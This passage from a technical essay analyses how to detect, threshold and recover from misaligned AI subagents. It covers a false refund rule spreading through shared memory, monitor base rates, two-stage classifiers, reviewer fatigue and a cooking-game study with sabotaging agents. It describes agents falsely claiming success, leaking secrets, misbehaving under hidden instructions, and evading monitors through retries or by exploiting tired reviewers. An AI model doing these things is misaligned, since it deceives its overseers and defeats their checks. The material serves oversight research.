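| The coordinator's briefing | Labels that list the summary | Rewrite it from the corrected summary |
| The code change | Labels that list the briefing | Reverse it, then retest later changes that build on it |
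| Subagents that are still running | The gate's log of who read what | Restart them without the false text |
| The 340 refunds | Payment records since the release | Review them individually |

Deleting the note fixes only the first row. The next subagent that asks about refunds will find the briefing, which still contains the rule, and may save the rule as a new note with the coordinator as its source. A reviewer who looks for confirmation will find the summary and the briefing, which seem to support each other although both came from the same mistake. If the company also deletes the note's label, the reviewer will have a harder time tracing both documents to that mistake.

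The company could instead restore a backup from before the error. This removes the note, both summaries and the code change, but also all the good work done since. The company has to restore the memory and the repository to the same point, because a subagent could otherwise read the false rule in the code and write it back to memory. Restoring the backup does not affect subagents already running or return the money.

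Selective repair preserves more work, but it depends on precise labels. The gate in the example records everything a subagent read as a possible source. Suppose the memory has 200 entries, ten of which trace back to the false note, and a subagent reads 20 entries at random before it writes a new one. It has about a 66% chance of reading at least one of the ten. After a few rounds, nearly every new entry would count as suspect, including many unrelated to refunds.

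The company can narrow the list by replaying individual steps. It gives the subagent the same task and entries, minus the suspect ones, and compares the results. Yang and colleagues recommend this controlled replay because a record of dependencies does not prove that one item caused another. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each comparison needs several runs. A full investigation could be expensive, so it makes sense to start with entries that affect payments, credentials or released code.

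Finally, the company has to check that the repair worked. It could ask a new subagent to process a €5 refund and see whether it requests approval. It should also search the memory and the code for rewordings of the rule, such as "small refunds are automatic", which a search for the original sentence would miss.

### How little researchers have tested

Little is known about how well any of this works in practice. Yang and colleagues found that studies evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment, and that researchers have studied how attacks spread much more than how to repair the damage afterwards. Of the 44 security evaluations they audited, 20 recorded complete runs, but only one of those reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. The other 19 may show that a false note and a bad code change occurred in the same run, but not that one led to the other.

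There is even less evidence on shared budgets and other limited resources. Yang and colleagues' table of representative work lists 19 studies on how attacks spread and persist, but only three on interference with shared resources or the control system. They count one of the three as direct evidence: CORBA, in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent. The quotas described above come from ordinary software practice, and few experiments show how well they hold against agents that try to exhaust a shared resource.

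A company could run a small test of its own recovery process. It could plant a note containing a harmless false rule in a copy of its system, let the subagents work for a day, and then ask its staff to remove every trace of the rule. It could then measure what share of the affected items the staff found, how much good work they lost, and whether the rule came back the next day.

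## Setting thresholds and acting on an alarm

The right threshold for holding an output depends on how rare misaligned outputs are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Removing a false note after it has spread takes much more work than holding it before it reaches a shared resource, which is a reason to hold outputs even on weak suspicion. However, each output held by mistake delays legitimate work and takes up someone's time.

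### How many flags are right

Suppose the billing system produces 10,000 outputs a day, and its screen has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Base rate | Misaligned outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 100 of 9,990 | 8% |

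The screen is equally good in every row. Only the number of harmless outputs that could trigger a false alarm changes. The same calculation in odds is

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate).

At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999 before a flag. A flag from the screen multiplies them by 90, to about 1 to 11. For half the flags to be right, the screen's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no loss of recall.

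*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for invented citations, points out that whichever of two screens has the higher ratio of recall to false-positive rate has the more reliable flags, whatever the base rate. But the base rate does determine whether the better screen is good enough. If 2% of citations are invented, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best checkers in that test is correct.

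In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) did this calculation for monitors of coding agents, using a base rate of 8.1%. A monitor built on GPT-4.1 mini had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so 60% of its flags would be right. A set of 847 search patterns had a recall of 86.1% but flagged 77.8% of harmless runs, so only 9% of its flags would be right, hardly better than picking runs at random. At a base rate of 0.1%, less than 2% of even the language-model monitor's flags would be right.

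### False alarms over a long run

A false-positive rate of 1% per step sounds low, but a harmless run of 100 independent steps triggers at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep that probability at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.05%.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, which helps a little. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studied an agent that held a secret, such as a password, while a second agent pressed it to share it for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a probe predicted whether that output would contain the secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of outputs in harmless control runs. On Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of its flags were right.

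Runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored outputs. If errors were independent, about 69% of these runs would have had at least one false alarm, and 59% actually did. If the company stopped every run at its first flag, it would lose most of its honest runs.

Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged about 5% of these honest runs, but it caught only 26% of the runs with a leak. A threshold set on the runs that had trained the probe flagged 29% of new honest runs instead of 5%. A company that wants to stop whole runs should therefore set a separate threshold for that purpose, based on complete honest runs that were not used to train the screen.

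### The costs of holding and releasing

Let p be the probability that an output is misaligned, given its score. Let C be the cost of wrongly holding a harmless output and L the loss from wrongly releasing a misaligned one. Holding the output costs (1 − p) × C on average, and releasing it costs p × L. The gate should hold the output if p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (C + L).

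A flag can therefore justify a hold even if it is probably wrong. When 8% of flags are right, holding is the better choice if L is more than about 11 times C.

To use the rule, the company has to convert scores into probabilities. The three-band screen from the first section put 20% of misaligned outputs and 1% of harmless ones in its high band, so a high score multiplies the odds by 20. At a base rate of 0.1%, an output in the high band is misaligned with a probability of about 2%. The figures for the middle and low bands are 1.5% and 0.005%. Suppose a wrongful hold costs €20:

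| Action | Loss if misaligned | Threshold | What the gate holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a note that the company can revoke | €180 | 10% | Nothing |
| Releasing code that it can roll back | €1,980 | 1% | High and middle bands |
| Sending customer data outside the company | €1,000,000 | 0.002% | Everything |

Irreversible actions have a much lower threshold because no rollback can reduce the loss. In the last row, even the lowest scores correspond to a probability above the threshold, so the gate should hold every such action. The screen can then only help decide which held actions to review first. Anthropic follows a similar principle in Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

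The penalties assigned to screening errors are often guesses. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assigned a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to missing an action that needed approval, and 50 to missing one that should never run. By the rule above, these penalties imply thresholds of about 17% and 2% for the two kinds of missed action. On 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents, the policy with the lowest total penalty for one language-model screen was to send nearly everything to a person.

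People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the same actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. If real reviewers differ as much, the company has to decide what counts as misaligned before it can estimate p.

### A cheap check before a costly one

An accurate screen may be too slow or expensive to run on every output. In two-stage screening, a cheap check reads everything and passes only the suspicious outputs to a costlier one. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), a study of factory inspection, gives the share that reaches the second stage as

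π × R + (1 − π) × F,

where π is the base rate, and R and F are the first stage's recall and false-positive rate. When misalignment is rare, the second term dominates and false alarms largely determine the cost. In the fabric study, the first stage forwarded 53% of images, and 85% of those were false alarms.

The classifier in Claude Code works this way. Its fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and leans toward blocking. Only flagged actions go to a second stage, which reads the same record but reasons before it decides. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the two stages together:

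| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data out missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. If 1% of actions were dangerous, the share of blocks that were correct would rise from 10% to 68%. That seems a good tradeoff for ordinary work. For an irreversible action, the company might prefer to act on the filter's flag alone.

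*CT0* (2026) reports that a similar two-stage arrangement for screening agents' actions took an average of 133 milliseconds per case, compared with 568 milliseconds for the second stage on its own. The first stage took 81 milliseconds per case and passed 21 of 236 cases to the second. The slowest cases improved less, because an escalated case goes through both stages.

Whatever the first stage misses never reaches the second. *Escalate or Close* (2026) shows how costly this can be, using attacks on websites. Jev, a commercial screening model, costs $25.59 per million requests, or about $93,000 a year for ten million requests a day. A cheaper first stage that forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic would avoid most of that cost. These are the results for a type of attack that was absent from training, in which a request tries to reach files outside the website's folder:

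| First stage | Attacks caught by the whole system |
|---|---|
| None (Jev reads everything) | 99% |
| Rules that score unusual requests | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| Statistics on short character sequences | 19% |

The rules did well here because they were not based on any particular attacks. But they flagged nothing unusual in most attempts to bypass a login, and the system that used them caught only 29% of these attempts.

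A poor first stage does even more damage if it can raise an alarm without confirmation from a later stage. In one system that Felicia and colleagues tested, the search patterns alone flagged or cleared every case they could classify with high confidence, and a language model judged only the rest. This system had a recall of 75.9% and a false-positive rate of 44.4%, far worse than the language model alone.

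The stage that uses less compute can also be the better detector if it has suitable training data. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim success when they have failed, as the testing subagent did. For the same amount of human review, simple text classifiers trained on labelled runs found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model judge.

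### When two screens miss the same things

The company could also run two complete screens on every output. The gate could hold an output if either screen flags it, or only if both do. If each screen has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, the results at a base rate of 0.1% are:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
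|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Hold if either flags | 99% | 2% | 5% |
| Hold only if both flag | 81% | 0.01% | 89% |

The 99% comes from multiplying the two miss rates: 10% × 10% = 1%. This is valid only if the second screen still misses just 10% of the outputs that the first one missed. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, both screens miss a share of

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

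If the two screens' misses have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, they miss the same outputs, and the second screen catches nothing more. The 89% also assumes that false alarms are independent. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) make this point about two-stage checks in *Agentic Security*: their advantage disappears as the two stages' errors become correlated.

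In practice, people do seem more likely to miss a dangerous command if the classifier also missed it. The professional testers in Anthropic's study rejected 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed.

Raghav tested whether a second check could make it safer to stop whole runs. He paired the probe with a text monitor that read the same input, and he stopped a run only if both flagged the same output. With false alarms again limited to one honest run in twenty, the best pairing caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. He recommends giving the second check different information, such as the drafted reply. Rereading the same record can still remove false alarms, as Anthropic's second stage does, but that stage cannot recover what the filter missed.

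### What many alarms do to reviewers

Many of these designs send flagged outputs to a human reviewer, so the number they can examine also limits the threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, the screen from the first table flags about 109 outputs a day. A reviewer who can examine 40 a day could keep up only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.3%.

The best direct evidence on overload comes from Anthropic's finding that these testers paid less attention as a session went on. Its data on ordinary users is consistent with this. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Perhaps people pay more attention to plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

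Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

If reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows, sending them more cases can make the system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

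| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. The simulation included a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When it escalated only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. These results depend on the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to data from people who review agents' actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, as Anthropic's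 did.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists measures that do not depend on a tired reviewer noticing the problem, including breaks, rotation between tasks, audits and canaries. A canary is a known bad case planted among the real ones to measure whether the reviewer catches it. The company could use the results to estimate r, the share of misaligned outputs that reviewers catch, and add it to the cost rule. Holding an output prevents only r × L of the expected loss, so the threshold becomes C / (C + r × L). With r at 13.6%, the threshold for releasing code rises from 1% to about 7%. The gate would then hold neither band, because the review would no longer be worth its cost. The company would do better to improve the review than to accept that threshold.

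### Responses to a flag

A person doesn't have to handle every flag. The company can choose among at least five responses:

| Response | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the subagent for clarification | The output is ambiguous and a delay is cheap | A misaligned subagent can invent a good explanation |
| Retry with a fresh agent | Something in the old conversation caused the problem | The new agent may have the same weights and read the same sources |
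| Hold for a person | The action is rare and costly | Reviewers are slow and become tired |
| Cut access | The subagent could do harm while somebody investigates | Its honest work stops too |
| Remove the component | Somebody has confirmed the problem, or it keeps returning | The team loses whatever that component did |

A false alarm does less harm when the response is mild, so milder responses can have a lower threshold. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) measured this for flags that only make a model rethink a step in its reasoning. In some configurations, a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy. The study covered ordinary reasoning errors, but a subagent with an unauthorised goal might rethink a step and reach the same decision.

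Retries also give a misaligned subagent more chances to get past the classifier. Anthropic therefore limits them in auto mode, where the system calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available. If a subagent tries three versions of a dangerous action and the classifier misses each with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%. The real figure may be lower because similar versions probably get similar verdicts, but a limit on retries is still necessary.

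A fresh agent should start without the old conversation. In the detective game described earlier, resetting only the flagged agent's step did not help, while restarting the whole conversation did. If a fresh agent triggers the same flag, the cause is more likely to be a shared source or the model itself, and another retry would be pointless.

Cutting a component's access or removing it requires stronger evidence than holding an output, and that evidence often arrives late. In development tests, Raghav's probe detected leaking outputs with an AUROC of 0.96 just before the agent wrote them. One step earlier the figure was 0.75, and for predicting whether a run would ever leak it was 0.53. Such a probe can justify holding the next output, but not removing an agent because it might misbehave later.

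An alarm can also come too early. Felicia and colleagues recorded when each monitor raised its first flag. Of the bad runs that the language model detected, it flagged 89% within three steps of the first harmful action. The search patterns did so in only 23%, no better than random timing, and on average their first flag came five steps before the agent did anything wrong.

### A misaligned cook in the kitchen

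Identifying the right component does not by itself repair the work. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested this in 720 episodes of a cooking game. Four agents built on GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to chop ingredients, cook soup and serve it, and they could chat while they worked. In three quarters of the episodes, one player had a hidden instruction to misbehave in about 30% of its actions:

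- The "Reneger" promised to do one thing and did another.
- The "Misallocator" did useful work that belonged to its teammates.
- The "Disruptor" put half-finished ingredients on tables far from where the team needed them next.

The other players could not change the culprit's behaviour by talking to it, so the team could recover only by reorganising around it. The researchers also compared two prompts for the honest players. The milder prompt told them to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant player about them. The stronger one also told them to identify who was causing the problem and confront that player directly. The naming figures are for the milder prompt:

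| Misaligned player | Episodes in which the team named it | Named it and described the problem in the same message | Soups served, milder prompt | Soups served, stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams named the Disruptor most often but hardly recovered from it. In 64 of 90 episodes, they repeated the same request, such as telling it to bring the tomato slice, without adding information. They saw that an ingredient was missing but not that the Disruptor had misplaced it several steps earlier. With the Reneger, a player could check a promise against the state of the kitchen and say, "the tomatoes are already in the pot—I'll go serve". In 48% of the corrections aimed at the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plan instead of giving an order.

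Heo and colleagues conclude that to recover, a team must name the culprit and describe the problem in the same message. The published averages for the Reneger are consistent with this, since teams that did both averaged 6.4 soups and teams that only named it averaged about 4.8. For the Disruptor, the gap was only about half a soup. The researchers did not control which messages the teams sent, so a clear diagnosis may partly be a sign of an easier episode.

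The stronger prompt helped against the Disruptor but reduced the output of teams without a culprit by 37.5%. Players on those teams blamed ordinary delays on somebody, and each accusation interrupted both the speaker and the player it addressed. The benefit of the stronger prompt is uncertain because the comparison uses only 30 pairs of episodes per row, and the milder prompt's average with a Disruptor is 4.7 elsewhere in the paper instead of 2.7.

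The cost rule also applies to this choice. With the stronger prompt, a healthy team loses 3.0 soups and a team with a Disruptor gains 2.1, so the prompt helps overall only if more than 3.0 / (3.0 + 2.1) ≈ 59% of teams have a Disruptor. In a billing system where misaligned subagents are rare, telling every subagent to look for culprits would probably do more harm than good. A separate monitor could look for culprits without interrupting the subagents' work.
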